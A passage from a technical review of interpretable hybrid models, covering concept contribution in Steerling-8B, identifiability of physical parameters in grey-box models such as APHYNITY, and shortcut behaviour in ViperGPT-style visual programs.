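| Known concept alignment (higher is better) | 3.730 | 3.770 | 3.810 |

These contribution scores don't separate known from unknown concepts, so a score of 0.893 is possible even when very little of the content is readable. Instruction training, which teaches the model to answer requests, raised the contribution score but also made the known and unknown parts overlap more than at either earlier stage.

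The formula's absolute values can also make the score overstate the concepts' contribution. Suppose the known concepts add 5 to a logit, the unknown ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 2. The score is 10/12, or 83%, although the concepts cancel out and the residual supplies the whole logit. The model chooses between tokens by comparing their logits, so a concept contribution that is the same for every token raises the score without affecting the choice. The Sidechannel Independence Score avoids both problems by checking whether the prediction changes.

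### Training without the residual

The developers tested whether the model needed the residual by training smaller versions, with about one billion parameters. Removing the residual necessarily raised concept contribution to 1.0, since ε disappears from the formula. But it also made the model less capable, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives the size of that gap as the reason for keeping the residual.

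Steerling-8B is about eight times the size of these test models, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much the residual contributes at full scale.

The result is more surprising given an earlier description of the design. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) described an output layer that receives only k + u. They reported that models with and without the concept module had nearly the same average accuracy on five benchmarks. The design included a residual by the February release. If the earlier description was complete, the two accounts conflict on how much a model loses without a residual.

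Guide Labs also removed the residual from the finished model, without retraining it, and reported only a small effect on several benchmarks. This result is better evidence that the concept module as a whole matters than the contribution score is, because it measures what the model can still do without the residual. It does not show how much of that performance depends on the named concepts. Removing k and u separately from the same model would help to show this.

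The results of the two removal tests are compatible if the residual matters mainly during training. The developers block token-prediction errors from passing back through the unknown concepts, at least in mid-training. If they did the same in the one-billion-parameter versions, the transformers trained without a residual would have had to learn from those errors largely through the known concepts.

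The unknown concepts are also less flexible than their number suggests. To save parameters, the developers built the vectors for all these concepts from 256 shared directions, although h has 4,096 dimensions. Any part of h outside those directions has to go through the known concepts or the residual.

The whole concept module's effect on performance is harder to establish at full size. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computation and different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the module's effect.

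### Does reliance on concepts grow with scale?

The paper's most ambitious claim is that models trained with more computation route more of each prediction through concepts. To test it, the developers trained models of many sizes, varying the computation across three orders of magnitude. Some were diffusion models, the fill-in-the-blank type that Steerling-8B belongs to, and others predicted one token after another. Concept contribution rose with computation in both types.

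The developers then fitted curves to predict how far the rise would continue. The simpler curve depends only on the amount of computation C:

contribution = e − A·C^(−β)

As C grows, the last term shrinks and the score approaches the ceiling e. A second curve treats the number of parameters and the number of training tokens separately. R² is the share of the variation between models that a curve explains.

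| Curve for the diffusion models | Ceiling | R² | Prediction for Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation only | 1.000 | 0.50 | 0.915 |
| Parameters and tokens | 0.864 | 0.88 | 0.844 |

The paper's statement that contribution rises toward one is based on the worse-fitting curve. Even for that curve, the 90% interval for the ceiling runs from 0.851 to 1. For the autoregressive models, the ceilings are 0.937 and 0.903.

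The paper compares these predictions with Steerling-8B's score of 0.876, which the model reached only after mid-training. The small models had no such stage, and mid-training deliberately put more pressure on the residual, so Steerling-8B's score before mid-training, 0.851, is a fairer comparison. That score is 0.064 below the prediction from computation alone and 0.007 above the other prediction. The evidence therefore supports a rise that levels off near 0.86 under the original training method. Since the metric includes unknown concepts, the rise doesn't show that larger models rely more on the named ones.

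### Changing the concepts

If predictions depend on a concept, changing that concept should change the text. The developers tested this by adding a concept's vector to h while the model generated text. Another language model rated how strongly the concept appeared and how fluent the text was, each from 0 to 2. Before mid-training, adding the vector raised the average concept rating from 0.033 to 1.072 but lowered fluency from 1.108 to 0.972. About a third of the concepts never activated in the concept module, no matter how strongly the developers added their vectors. Mid-training, which included training the model to respond to added vectors, raised the concept rating to 1.247 and fluency to 1.064.

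This shows that the vectors can steer the text, but not that the model normally relies on them. Adding a vector changes h before it enters the concept module, so the change can reach the output through the residual even if the concept's activation stays near zero.

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested the released model independently in *Interpretability without actionability*. They gave it 400 short medical cases and asked whether each contained a hazard that required action. They then set the activations of the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard to fixed values. On the 132 hazards in cases a physician wrote for the study, the best setting, zero, corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but undid 25 of 47 correct detections. Setting random concepts to zero corrected 26 and undid 29, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.84).

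Basu and colleagues infer that the concepts contribute almost nothing, because 99.92% of the activations were below 0.01. But the remaining 0.08% is about 27 concepts per case. The mid-training design uses only the 32 strongest known concepts at each token, so nearly all the others should have low activations. The active concepts' contribution also depends on their vectors, and the study didn't measure that contribution.

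The result for random concepts also raises doubts about the test. Most random concepts already have activations very close to zero, so setting them to zero should change almost nothing, yet the model's answer changed on 55 of the 132 hazards. Much of that change probably came from randomness in how the model picks its words. The model was also poor at the task, flagging 35% of the hazardous cases and 30% of the harmless ones. With answers this unstable, the test could easily have missed a real effect of the concepts.

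## Physical equations combined with a neural correction term

Scientists often know part of the equation that governs a system and let a neural network learn the rest, creating a grey-box model. The readable part is the equation, especially its parameters, such as a pendulum's frequency, which have meaning outside the model. The network adds a correction for whatever the equation omits. As in Steerling-8B, the sum can be right even when the readable part is wrong.

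### A perfect fit with the wrong frequency

A pendulum with friction follows the equation

acceleration = −ω² sin θ − k·v

Here θ is the angle, v is the rate at which the angle changes, and k is the strength of the friction. ω is the frequency of small swings without friction, in radians per unit of time. Suppose a scientist leaves friction out of the equation and adds a network g to make up for it:

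acceleration = −a sin θ + g(θ, v)

Training adjusts both g and a, the estimate of ω², to match recorded swings. The model matches the true equation exactly whenever

g(θ, v) = (a − ω²) sin θ − k·v

A flexible network can learn this function for any value of a. If ω² is 4 and the estimate a is 9, the network only has to add 5 sin θ to the friction term. The predictions are then the same as with the right estimate, so a perfect fit gives no information about the frequency. Even a = 0 works, because the network can model the entire dynamics.

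Takeishi (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation*, describes the problem with a profile loss:

J(a) = min over g of L(a, g)

L is the prediction error, so J(a) is the lowest error the model can reach with the parameter fixed at a. If the network is flexible enough, J is nearly the same for every a and has no clear minimum.

Takeishi also found this failure with measurements from a real wind tunnel. The equation related air pressure to fan speed and had one unknown parameter, a ratio between 0 and 1 with a reference value of 0.7. The estimate from ordinary training was off by 0.696, which puts it near 0. Yet the prediction error was only slightly higher than that of the best method, 53.1 compared with 50.9, even though the best method's estimate of the ratio was off by just 0.019.

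### Choosing the smallest correction

Yin, Le Guen and colleagues (2020), in *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting*, proposed a rule for choosing among the perfect fits, which is to take the one with the smallest network term. They call the method APHYNITY. If F is the true behaviour and 𝓕 is the family of candidate equations, the problem is

minimize ‖g‖ subject to f + g = F, with f in 𝓕

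The norm ‖g‖ measures the size of the correction over the states in the training data. Since g must equal F − f, the problem amounts to finding the candidate equation closest to F.

The set 𝓕 is called proximinal if every F has a closest candidate f* in 𝓕, meaning that ‖F − f*‖ ≤ ‖F − f‖ for all f in 𝓕. If 𝓕 is a Chebyshev set, f* is also unique, so the inequality is strict whenever f differs from f*.

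A shape may have no closest point to a given point, or more than one. A disc without its edge has no closest point to a point outside it, because one can always move a little nearer. A circle has a closest point to every point in the plane, but all its points are equally close to its centre. A filled disc with its edge always has exactly one closest point. With the least-squares distance that Yin and colleagues use, any closed convex family has exactly one closest member (closed means that the family includes its edge, and convex means that it includes the straight line between any two members). The frictionless pendulums form such a family, because varying a traces out a half-line.

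In practice, training minimizes ‖g‖ + λ × prediction error and raises λ while errors remain. This prioritizes fitting the data over keeping the neural correction g small.

### When the smallest correction gives the wrong frequency

Uniqueness guarantees a single answer, which need not be the true parameter. Yin and colleagues write that their guarantees enable recovery of the proper physical parameters, but for the pendulum this holds only under a further condition. The squared size of the correction is

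‖g‖² = Σ [(a − ω²) sin θ − k·v]²

where the sum runs over the recorded states. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives

a = ω² + k · (Σ v sin θ) / (Σ sin² θ)

The estimate is right only if there is no friction or if the products of v and sin θ add up to zero over the data. Otherwise part of the friction looks like gravity, and the rule assigns it to the equation.

Real recordings can easily violate this condition. Over a continuous recording, the integral of v sin θ equals cos θ at the start minus cos θ at the end. For a pendulum released at an angle and recorded until it stops, the integral is negative, so the estimated frequency is too low. Recording for longer doesn't help once the pendulum has stopped.

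The paper's own worked example has this problem. It uses small swings, for which sin θ is close to θ, with ω² = 2, k = 2 and the trajectory θ = e^(−t) cos t. Yin and colleagues conclude that the smallest correction gives a = 2. But over the whole trajectory the integral of θv is −1/2 and that of θ² is 3/8, so the formula gives

a = 2 + 2 · (−1/2) / (3/8) = −2/3

They require a to be positive, so the rule would give the smallest value allowed. The squared size of the correction is 3 at the true value of a and 0.5 near a = 0.

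Friction is unusually strong in that example. For small swings released from rest and recorded until they die out, the formula reduces to a = ω⁴ / (ω² + k²), which is close to ω² when friction is weak. With the friction used in the paper's pendulum experiments, k = 0.2, the estimated period would be about 2% too long for a true period of 6, or 7% too long for a true period of 12 (the paper gives both periods). The measured error was 4.0%, but the comparison is only rough because the starting conditions varied.

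The bias can't cancel in the Duffing oscillator, a spring whose pull weakens as it stretches. In Takeishi's version, the acceleration is −x + x³, and the scientist knows only the form −a·x. Making the network's correction as small as possible gives a = 1 − Σx⁴ / Σx², which is always below the true value of 1. If the recorded positions were spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, a would be 0.85. In Takeishi's experiment, penalizing the size of the network's term gave an error of 0.187.

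### Parameter errors with and without the constraint

Yin and colleagues tested APHYNITY on simulated data, where they knew the true parameters. Besides the pendulum, they used a damped wave and a reaction-diffusion system, in which two chemicals spread and react. They compared the equation alone, the equation with an ordinary network, and the equation with a network kept as small as possible.

| Average parameter error (%) | Equation alone | Network, no constraint | Smallest network (APHYNITY) |
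|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction-diffusion, reactions omitted | 67.6 | 8.4 | 2.3 |
| Reaction-diffusion, full equation | 0.17 | 25.4 | 0.096 |
| Wave, damping omitted | 10.4 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Wave, full equation | 1.38 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Pendulum, friction omitted | 13.2 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Pendulum, full equation | 0.45 | 4.65 | 0.39 |

(The paper's main text gives 6.39% instead of 8.4% in the first row.)

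The clearest evidence of a shortcut comes from two of the full equations. The reaction-diffusion equation needed no correction, yet adding an unconstrained network raised its parameter error from 0.17% to 25.4%. For the pendulum, the error rose from 0.45% to 4.65%. The constraint eliminated the increase in both cases.

When the equation was incomplete, most of the improvement came from adding any network at all. Fitting the equation alone distorts its parameters to compensate for the missing friction, and a network can account for that friction instead. For the pendulum, the constraint reduced the error only from 4.5% to 4.0%. A perfect fit is possible at any frequency, but unconstrained training did not select one at random and came much closer to the true parameters than the derivation requires.

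The problem is harder when each recording has its own parameters, which a second network must estimate from the first few observations. When the equation omitted friction, APHYNITY reduced the error in the pendulum's period from 21.5% to 5.0%. With the full equation, the error in the friction coefficient fell from 152% but was still 62%.

### Inferring the parameter from each recording

Takeishi and Kalousis (2021) worked on this harder problem in *Physics-Integrated Variational Autoencoders for Robust and Interpretable Generative Modeling*. A variational autoencoder has an encoder that compresses each recording into a few numbers and a decoder that reconstructs the recording from them. In their version, one number is supposed to be the pendulum's ω, which the decoder uses in the known equation. The other numbers go to neural networks that correct the result.

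They added two kinds of regularizer, training terms that discourage unwanted solutions. One penalizes the difference between the full model and a version with the correcting networks disabled, much as the sidechannel penalty does for concept models. This penalty also works when the network transforms the equation's output instead of adding to it.

The other kind trains the encoder on artificial recordings. The equation generates a recording from a chosen ω, and the encoder has to recover that value. Real recordings include friction and an outside force, so the encoder's first stage learns to convert them into what the equation alone would produce.

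| Pendulum model | Reconstruction error | Error in ω |
|---|---|---|
| Equation alone | 1.55 | 0.232 |
| Equation and networks, no regularizers | 0.370 | 1.04 |
| Equation and networks, all regularizers | 0.363 | 0.229 |
| Same, without the penalty on the networks' contribution | 0.396 | 0.889 |

The second and third models reconstruct the recordings about equally well, but one has more than four times the other's error in ω. An error of 1.04 is large, since ω was about 2.15 for one of the pendulums the paper illustrates. The regularizers only restored the accuracy that the equation had on its own, so the networks improved the reconstruction but not the estimate of ω.

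On the pendulum, most of the benefit came from the penalty on the networks' contribution. In a second simulation, of heat-like spreading in a moving fluid, removing any one regularizer at least quadrupled the parameter error.

### Smallest, simplest or orthogonal

Recent methods still restrict the network but differ in how they do it. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning* seeks the simplest correction, which may not be the smallest. For the Duffing oscillator, x³ alone is arguably a simpler correction than x³ minus a multiple of x, even though the second is smaller over the data.

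Takeishi's measure of simplicity is how precisely training has to set the network's weights. It replaces the profile loss with

J̄(a) = J(a) − log V(a)

where V(a) is larger when more settings of the weights fit nearly as well as the best one. J̄ is too hard to compute directly, so Takeishi approximates the idea with sharpness-aware minimization. At each step, this method moves the network's weights a short distance in the direction that most increases the error, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. Solutions that work only with finely tuned weights do badly under this treatment.

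The physical parameter stays fixed during the temporary move, because a good solution should be sensitive to it. When one variant moved the parameter too, the pendulum's frequency error rose from 0.0037 to 0.037.

On the Duffing oscillator, the error was 0.187 with the size penalty and 0.013 with Takeishi's method. On the pendulum, the size penalty estimated the frequency better, with an error of 0.00037 against 0.0040, but its prediction error was 0.431, compared with 0.082 for Takeishi's method and 0.091 for ordinary training. A penalty strong enough to estimate the frequency accurately evidently left the network too weak to model the friction.

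These parameter errors are optimistic for every method, because Takeishi reported the models whose estimates came closest to the true or reference parameter. A scientist who doesn't know the parameter can't select a model this way, and Takeishi explains that prediction error is a poor substitute. There is also no proof that the simplest correction goes with the true parameter. The paper gives a condition under which it does, but doesn't establish when real systems meet it.

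An older alternative penalizes only the part of the network's output that the equation could have produced. *Physics-Guided Neural Networks for Feedforward Control* (2022) introduced this orthogonal penalty to keep the equation's coefficients unique and interpretable, and *Learning for Precision Motion of an Interventional X-ray System* (2023) applied it to a medical imaging machine. For the pendulum, it would penalize any multiple of sin θ in the network's output but not the rest of the friction, which should avoid the loss of accuracy from shrinking the whole network.

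However, making g orthogonal to sin θ would not remove the bias, because it means setting Σ g sin θ to zero, which gives the same formula for a as before. *OrthoReg* (2026) likewise shows that a penalty on the network's size turns the choice of equation into a least-squares fit. It also notes that Yin and colleagues' guarantees apply when the family of candidate equations is fixed.

Some researchers check the finished model instead. *Hybrid System Identification of Electric Freight Transition Dynamics* (2026) divides the size of the neural correction by that of the physical term and treats a ratio far below 1 as the desired result. A ratio above 1 is a warning, but a low ratio is weak evidence that the parameters are right. In one of Yin and colleagues' wave experiments, the neural term of a model compared with APHYNITY had a squared size of only 0.00024, but the model's error in the wave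 speed was 12.1%. APHYNITY's neural term had a squared size of 71, and its error was 0.31%. The other model's neural term was small because it had not learned to model the damping.

### Order of the parts and extra information

The order of the network and the equation also matters. *Hybrid Generative Modeling for Incomplete Physics* (2025) points out that a network applied after the equation can override it, whereas an equation applied after the network can't be ignored. Even in the second case, the estimate of the equation's parameter can be wrong. For example, if the network doubles every angle before passing it to the small-swing equation, an estimate of *a* that is half the true value gives the right acceleration.

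Other work uses information beyond the fit. Singh, Lavda and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Grey-Box Dynamics Matching*, describe inferring parameters from observed trajectories as a potentially ill-posed problem, meaning the data may not determine a single stable answer. Ye, Tolou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Identifiability of Hybrid Deep Generative Models*, argue that existing models like those of Takeishi and Kalousis can't be shown to have identifiable parameters without additional observed variables. They propose meta-learning, which trains a model across many related tasks, to establish identifiability without those variables.

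The most direct help is to measure what the equation alone should output. These measurements serve the same purpose as the module-output labels in the text network. Takeishi notes that learning would be trivial if such data were available throughout, and that some methods already use a small amount of it. For the pendulum, this small amount would be a few recorded swings with almost no friction.

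## Visual programs that can call a complete question-answering model

In the systems described so far, the readable parts failed because they were trained alongside an opaque component that could reduce the error without them. ViperGPT, a 2023 system for answering questions about images, combines existing models without training them together, and one of those models can answer the whole question by itself.

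*ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) uses Codex, a language model that writes code, to answer questions about images. Codex receives the question and a description of several tools, but not the image. It writes a Python program that calls the tools, and the ordinary Python interpreter runs the program. `find` returns the regions of the image that contain a named object, `verify_property` checks whether an object has a property such as a colour, and `compute_depth` estimates how far away something is. `llm_query` sends a text question to GPT-3, another language model.

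`simple_query` sends an image and a question to BLIP-2, a vision-language model that replies in text. Surís and colleagues meant the function for basic questions such as "What animal is this?", but it accepts any question.

### One question, two programs

One example in their prompt concerns the question "Is there a backpack to the right of the man?" In simplified form, the main route through the program is

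```
men = image.find("man")
backpacks = image.find("backpack")
return any(b.horizontal_center > men[0].horizontal_center
           for b in backpacks)
```

If `find` doesn't locate a man, the program takes another route:

```
return image.simple_query("Is there a backpack to the right of the man?")
```

Here BLIP-2 is only a fallback. Elsewhere, the description of `simple_query` includes the question "What is in front of the horse?", with a comment that it contains a relation, "so ask directly". "To the right of" is also a relation, so the description gave Codex some encouragement to skip the decomposition.

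Surís and colleagues say that ViperGPT avoids the problem of unfaithful modules, which Subramanian and colleagues found in 2020. They write that their approach "guarantees faithfulness by construction" and that the intermediate values give a "fully faithful interpretation" of the answer.

This claim is partly right. Python computes the answer from the values in the program, and `find` was not trained on final answers, so it could not have learned to perform `verify_property`'s task. But the one-line program is just as faithful as the long one. It correctly shows that BLIP-2 answered the question, but gives no reason for the answer. The guarantee also doesn't cover whether a tool's output is correct, which module-wise faithfulness measures.

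ViperGPT's shortcut is at least visible, since anyone who reads the line above can see where the answer came from. In the text network, nobody could tell from the program that `find` had already picked out the longest field goal.

### Comparing ViperGPT with the model inside it

In the original paper, ViperGPT beat BLIP-2 by 48.1% to 44.7% on GQA, which tests multi-step questions, and by 51.9% to 45.9% on OK-VQA, which requires outside knowledge. In *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition*, Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun (2023) tested whether ViperGPT's tools other than BLIP-2 were responsible for the higher scores.

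Surís and colleagues chose a different set of tools for each benchmark. Khandelwal and colleagues gave Codex the full set every time, because BLIP-2 is not adjusted for each task either. With the full set, the system's average score on GQA and OK-VQA fell from 8.7 points above BLIP-2's to 0.8 points below it.

The 8.7-point gain compares ViperGPT's published scores with a new run of BLIP-2, which scored three to five points below its own published results. With published scores for both systems, the gain is 4.7 points. Khandelwal and colleagues argue for their comparison because they ran BLIP-2 with the settings that ViperGPT uses. When they ran both systems themselves, ViperGPT had no average advantage. However, they couldn't reproduce ViperGPT exactly because its task-specific prompts weren't available, so different prompts may account for some of the drop in its scores.

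For OK-VQA, Codex could call only `simple_query` and `llm_query`, so BLIP-2 was the only model that could process the image. The larger of ViperGPT's two gains therefore came from a version without `find`, `verify_property` or `compute_depth`. The example program for that benchmark gets one of its two guesses by passing the whole question to BLIP-2, then combines the guesses.

Khandelwal and colleagues also removed tools from the full set and tested the system on five benchmarks: GQA, OK-VQA, VQAv2 (mostly basic perception), A-OKVQA (knowledge and common sense) and ScienceQA (school science). They report two scores for free-text answers. The standard score compares the answer's wording with human answers, so it can mark "riding a horse" wrong when the expected answer is "horseback riding". The other uses InstructGPT, a language model, to judge whether the system's answer is correct, given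 the question and the accepted answers.

| Accuracy (%), standard / language-model grader | BLIP-2 alone | ViperGPT, all tools | Without BLIP-2 | Only BLIP-2, general examples | Only BLIP-2, examples from the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 60.8 / 64.8 | 62.1 / 63.9 | 45.0 / 55.0 | 59.3 / 61.0 | 62.9 / 64.4 |
| GQA | 41.9 / 51.1 | 44.0 / 52.6 | 31.8 / 46.9 | 34.7 / 45.5 | 39.0 / 47.8 |
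| OK-VQA | 40.8 / 59.5 | 37.2 / 57.1 | 7.7 / 49.6 | 36.0 / 53.0 | 36.4 / 53.8 |
| A-OKVQA | 31.8 / 63.5 | 39.5 / 61.7 | 4.9 / 44.9 | 39.3 / 57.8 | 29.9 / 47.2 |
| A-OKVQA, multiple choice | 26.2 | 52.9 | 43.1 | 58.9 | 56.6 |
| ScienceQA, multiple choice | 37.0 | 36.0 | 33.2 | 47.7 | 46.6 |

### With BLIP-2 as the only tool

With every tool except `simple_query` removed, ViperGPT reached 95% of its original accuracy on free-text questions and 122% on multiple choice. These averages use whichever of two sets of examples worked better on each benchmark. If the same set is used throughout, the free-text figure is 91% or 92%, depending on the set. Under the standard score, the 95% becomes 97%, so this result hardly depends on the grader.

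An increase to 122% is odd because the system has only lost tools. One possible reason is that longer programs fail more often. With all tools, 14% of the programs for A-OKVQA's multiple-choice questions and 21% of those for ScienceQA failed to finish running. Failures on that scale could account for most of the gains of 6.0 and 11.7 points if the simpler programs ran reliably, but Khandelwal and colleagues don't report how often the simpler programs failed.

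BLIP-2's multiple-choice scores are a poor baseline. On A-OKVQA, 63.5% of its free-text answers were correct according to the language-model grader, but it scored only 26.2% when choosing from a list, which ought to be easier. When tested by itself, BLIP-2 selected the option it gave the highest probability, whereas InstructGPT matched ViperGPT's free-text answer to the nearest option. ViperGPT's large lead on that benchmark may come more from this matching than from its programs.

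Writing the steps as Python also seems to matter less than one might expect. Khandelwal and colleagues built a version in which InstructGPT asks BLIP-2 one follow-up question at a time in English and then gives the final answer. This version reached about 92% of the BLIP-2-only programs' accuracy on free-text questions and was more accurate than them on multiple choice, with 63.0% against 58.9% on A-OKVQA and 64.6% against 47.7% on ScienceQA.

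The averages do hide some work by the other tools. On GQA, ViperGPT beat BLIP-2 by 80% to 72% on whether an object is present, and by 67% to 58% on whether it has a given property. But on questions that ask which of two categories an object belongs to, ViperGPT scored 53% and BLIP-2 84%. (The paper labels these figures failure rates, but they fit its overall results only as accuracies.)

### Without BLIP-2, how much is guesswork?

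The opposite test, removing BLIP-2, seems to contradict these findings. ViperGPT kept 84% of its accuracy on free-text questions and 87% on multiple-choice questions. Khandelwal and colleagues interpret this as robustness, because the other tools can compensate for BLIP-2's absence.

The 84% figure depends heavily on the language-model grader. Under the standard score, accuracy fell from 37.2% to 7.7% on OK-VQA and from 39.5% to 4.9% on A-OKVQA. The share of accuracy retained, averaged over the four free-text benchmarks in the same way as the 84%, is 44%.

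Neither score is clearly right. The standard score is too strict for a system that has lost its source of short answers and may reply in whole sentences. Khandelwal and colleagues checked small samples from VQAv2, GQA and A-OKVQA by hand and found that when the two scores disagreed, the language-model grader was right 93% of the time, but none of those answers came from the version without BLIP-2. InstructGPT also grades without the image, so it may accept an answer just because it sounds plausible.

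Plausible answers are easy to produce without seeing the image. For example, the original OK-VQA prompt includes the question "Who is famous for allegedly doing this in a lightning storm?", and Benjamin Franklin is a good guess even without the picture. Without BLIP-2, most free-text answers have to come from InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 behind `llm_query`, or from Codex, which can write an answer directly into the program. Neither sees the image, although `find` and `verify_property` can still supply facts about it.

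The multiple-choice result has a similar weakness. On ScienceQA, BLIP-2 alone, the full system and the system without BLIP-2 all scored between 33% and 37%. Some questions have only two options, such as "push" and "pull", so with scores this low, many of the correct answers could be guesses.

Khandelwal and colleagues report no test without the image. One way to do this would be to run the programs, with BLIP-2 removed, on unrelated photographs. Any remaining accuracy would have to come from the question. Until someone runs this test, the 84% is weak evidence that the other tools can replace BLIP-2.

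### What the missing count would add

Removing a tool from the prompt also makes Codex write new programs with the remaining tools. The ablations therefore measure what ViperGPT can do under each restriction, not which tools it relies on when all are available. For example, ViperGPT could send 90% of questions to BLIP-2 when it is available, yet still answer them using other tools when it is removed.

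Counting the programs that simply forward the question would settle this, and it would be easy because the forwarded question appears in the code. Khandelwal and colleagues note that the BLIP-2-only version often calls BLIP-2 in a single step, and that the full version tends to default to BLIP-2 on ScienceQA, but they give no numbers. There seems to be no later count for visual programs. The closest research is on agents trained to use image tools. *$R^2$* (2026) reports the average number of calls per question, and *VisualToolAgent (VisTA)* (2025) rewards tool choices by comparing answers with and without the tool.

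The case shows only that readable tools can add very little when the system includes a model that already answers the question. It can't show how a black-box module affects what the rest of a system learns, because Codex, BLIP-2 and `find` were all trained before they were connected. `simple_query` therefore didn't take training away from the readable tools or change an encoder, as `extract-answer` may have done.

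### Restricting the tools

Surís and colleagues tested ViperGPT without `simple_query` on RefCOCO, where the system has to draw a box around the object that a phrase describes. They left the tool out of the prompt. ViperGPT scored 72.0%, while GLIP, the detector behind `find`, scored 55.0% alone. The program clearly did something that passing the whole phrase to `find`, its strongest obvious shortcut, could not.

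They also replaced each tool's output with an uninformative default, such as the whole image for `find`, and measured the drop in performance. The image tools and the Python operations were about equally important. This is a good test of whether a program uses its parts, but they report it only for RefCOCO, where the shortcut wasn't available.

Designers can also keep the question-answering tool but narrow its job. *Visual Programming* (2022), which introduced a system similar to ViperGPT, describes using its question-answering model for simpler tasks, such as identifying what is in a patch of the image, rather than for the original question. Marsili and Gkioxari (2025), in *No Labels, No Problem*, present VALOR, whose programs have three tools. One detects objects, one measures depth, and one uses GPT-5-mini to answer questions about an object's attributes from a crop around it. GPT-5-mini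 could attempt the whole question. Only the tool's description restricts it to crops, so the restriction depends on the program writer following that description.

Marsili and Gkioxari tested four models both as program writers that couldn't see the image and as models that answered directly from it. Comparing the results gives an idea of how much the restriction reduces performance.

| Accuracy (%), direct answer / program | Omni3D-Bench (3D measurement) | RoboSpatial (spatial relations) | CountBenchQA (counting) |
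|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.0 / 38.0 | 57.9 / 56.6 | 84.7 / 67.6 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 34.6 / 37.0 | 60.9 / 57.0 | 88.6 / 62.1 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 32.5 / 43.6 | 59.6 / 55.7 | 77.6 / 65.2 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 22.7 / 32.0 | 39.9 / 58.3 | 71.5 / 66.2 |

Programs did better than direct answering on 3D measurement, which requires combining depths and sizes, though that test has only 100 questions and two of the four differences are small. On spatial relations, programs lowered three models' scores by up to 4 points but raised the score of Llama-3.2-11B, by far the weakest at answering directly, by 18. On counting, they lowered scores by 5 to 27 points. This suggests that the programs seldom forwarded counting questions to GPT-5-mini, which would presumably have done better with the whole image.

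An experiment by Marsili and Gkioxari gives more direct evidence that VALOR's answers depend on its detector. They improved the detector and reran the same programs. Accuracy rose from 67.6% to 75.9% on counting and from 61.8% to 69.5% on RoboSpatial. If GPT-5-mini had been answering most of these questions alone, a better detector would have made little difference. This argument doesn't apply to Omni3D-Bench, where accuracy barely changed, from 43.9% to 44.0%.

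### Training the program writer

Training the model that writes the programs can reintroduce the shortcut, depending on the reward. In *Self-Training Large Language Models for Improved Visual Program Synthesis With Visual Reinforcement*, Khan, BG and colleagues (2024) had a language model write programs with ViperGPT's tools, kept the programs that gave the correct answer, trained the model on them, and repeated the process. A program that passes the whole question to the question-answering model gets the same reward as one that breaks the question into steps, as long as both give the correct answer.

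Suppose forwarding is right 60% of the time on some type of question, decomposing is right 50% of the time, and the model starts out doing each equally often. Keeping only the correct programs multiplies the odds of forwarding by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. If the retrained model reproduces the proportions it was trained on, the odds reach about 6.2 to 1 after ten rounds, and it forwards 86% of these questions. If decomposing is more accurate, the model shifts toward decomposing instead.

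Khan and colleagues found that repeated training made the programs worse, because it rewarded flawed reasoning that happened to give the right answer. Adding a few human-corrected programs as examples stabilized the training, and accuracy on GQA rose from 50.0% to 59.2%. The number of distinct program structures fell by almost half. They didn't measure forwarding, so this drop might reflect more forwarding or just fewer bad programs. The examples in the paper suggest that forwarding didn't increase. In one, the trained model adds a check that a basket is plastic, which the untrained model had left out.

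Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Unit Tests for More Robust Visual Programming*, estimated how common such lucky programs are by having people read 100 programs that had answered correctly. According to the abstract, 33% of these programs were incorrect. The introduction gives 33% as the share that were correct, but this must be a slip, because it also equates 70% of the incorrect programs with 23% of the total, which works only if 33% were incorrect. A later section counts 77% as fully correct, so the share with some fault is between 23% and 33%.

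Their remedy is to run each program on generated images with known answers. Selecting the program that passed the most tests raised the share of fully correct programs to 86%. Rewarding the program writer for passing tests gave accuracy 1.3 points higher on average than rewarding it for correct answers. But a program that just forwards the question to a question-answering model passes whenever that model answers correctly on the test images, so the tests catch faulty logic but don't detect when a program has no logic of its own.

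Panagopoulou and colleagues also use an end-to-end model openly, as a fallback. With CodeLlama-7B writing one program per question, accuracy on GQA was 36.0%. It rose to 44.9% when the fallback answered after a program crashed, and to 54.2% when the fallback also replaced programs that scored too low on the tests. They acknowledge that the fallback is less interpretable. *PropTest* (2024) makes the related point that visual programs are worth using only if they are right more often than "their fallback VLM" (vision-language model). A system with an explicit fallback can at least show users which answers came from a program.

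To set the reward in VALOR's training, Gemini-2.5-Flash reads the plan and the code and judges whether the logic is sound, whether the plan covers every property and spatial relation in the question, and whether the code follows the plan. The reward ignores the answer, so a program that forwards the question to a question-answering model gets no extra reward when that model answers correctly. This training raised accuracy on Omni3D-Bench from 37.5% to 43.9% but did not improve counting.

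The method needs a strong judge. Gemini's judgments matched human labels in 87% of 100 cases, while those of the open model Qwen3-8B matched in only 15%. The judge is also not given the tools' outputs, so it can approve a sound program for counting helmets even when the detector mistakes baseball caps for helmets, as in one of Marsili and Gkioxari's examples.

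## Language models that solve the problem before writing the program

The language model that wrote ViperGPT's programs couldn't see the image, so it couldn't answer the question itself. But a language model that turns a written puzzle into a program reads the whole puzzle. Many current models also write a long reasoning trace in ordinary language before they write any code. They can find the answer in that trace, so the program no longer has to compute it.

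A language model used as a formalizer translates the problem into a program. A solver, which is conventional software that searches for values satisfying a set of constraints, then runs the program to find the answer. Solvers are reliable but need precise logical input, as the survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) notes, and the formalizer supplies it.

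This division of labour guarantees that any answer the solver returns satisfies every constraint in the program, and that if the solver proves no answer exists, the program has none. The guarantee covers only the program, so if the formalizer leaves out a constraint, the solver gives an exact answer to a different problem. If the program merely prints an answer from the trace, there is no guarantee.

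### One puzzle, four programs

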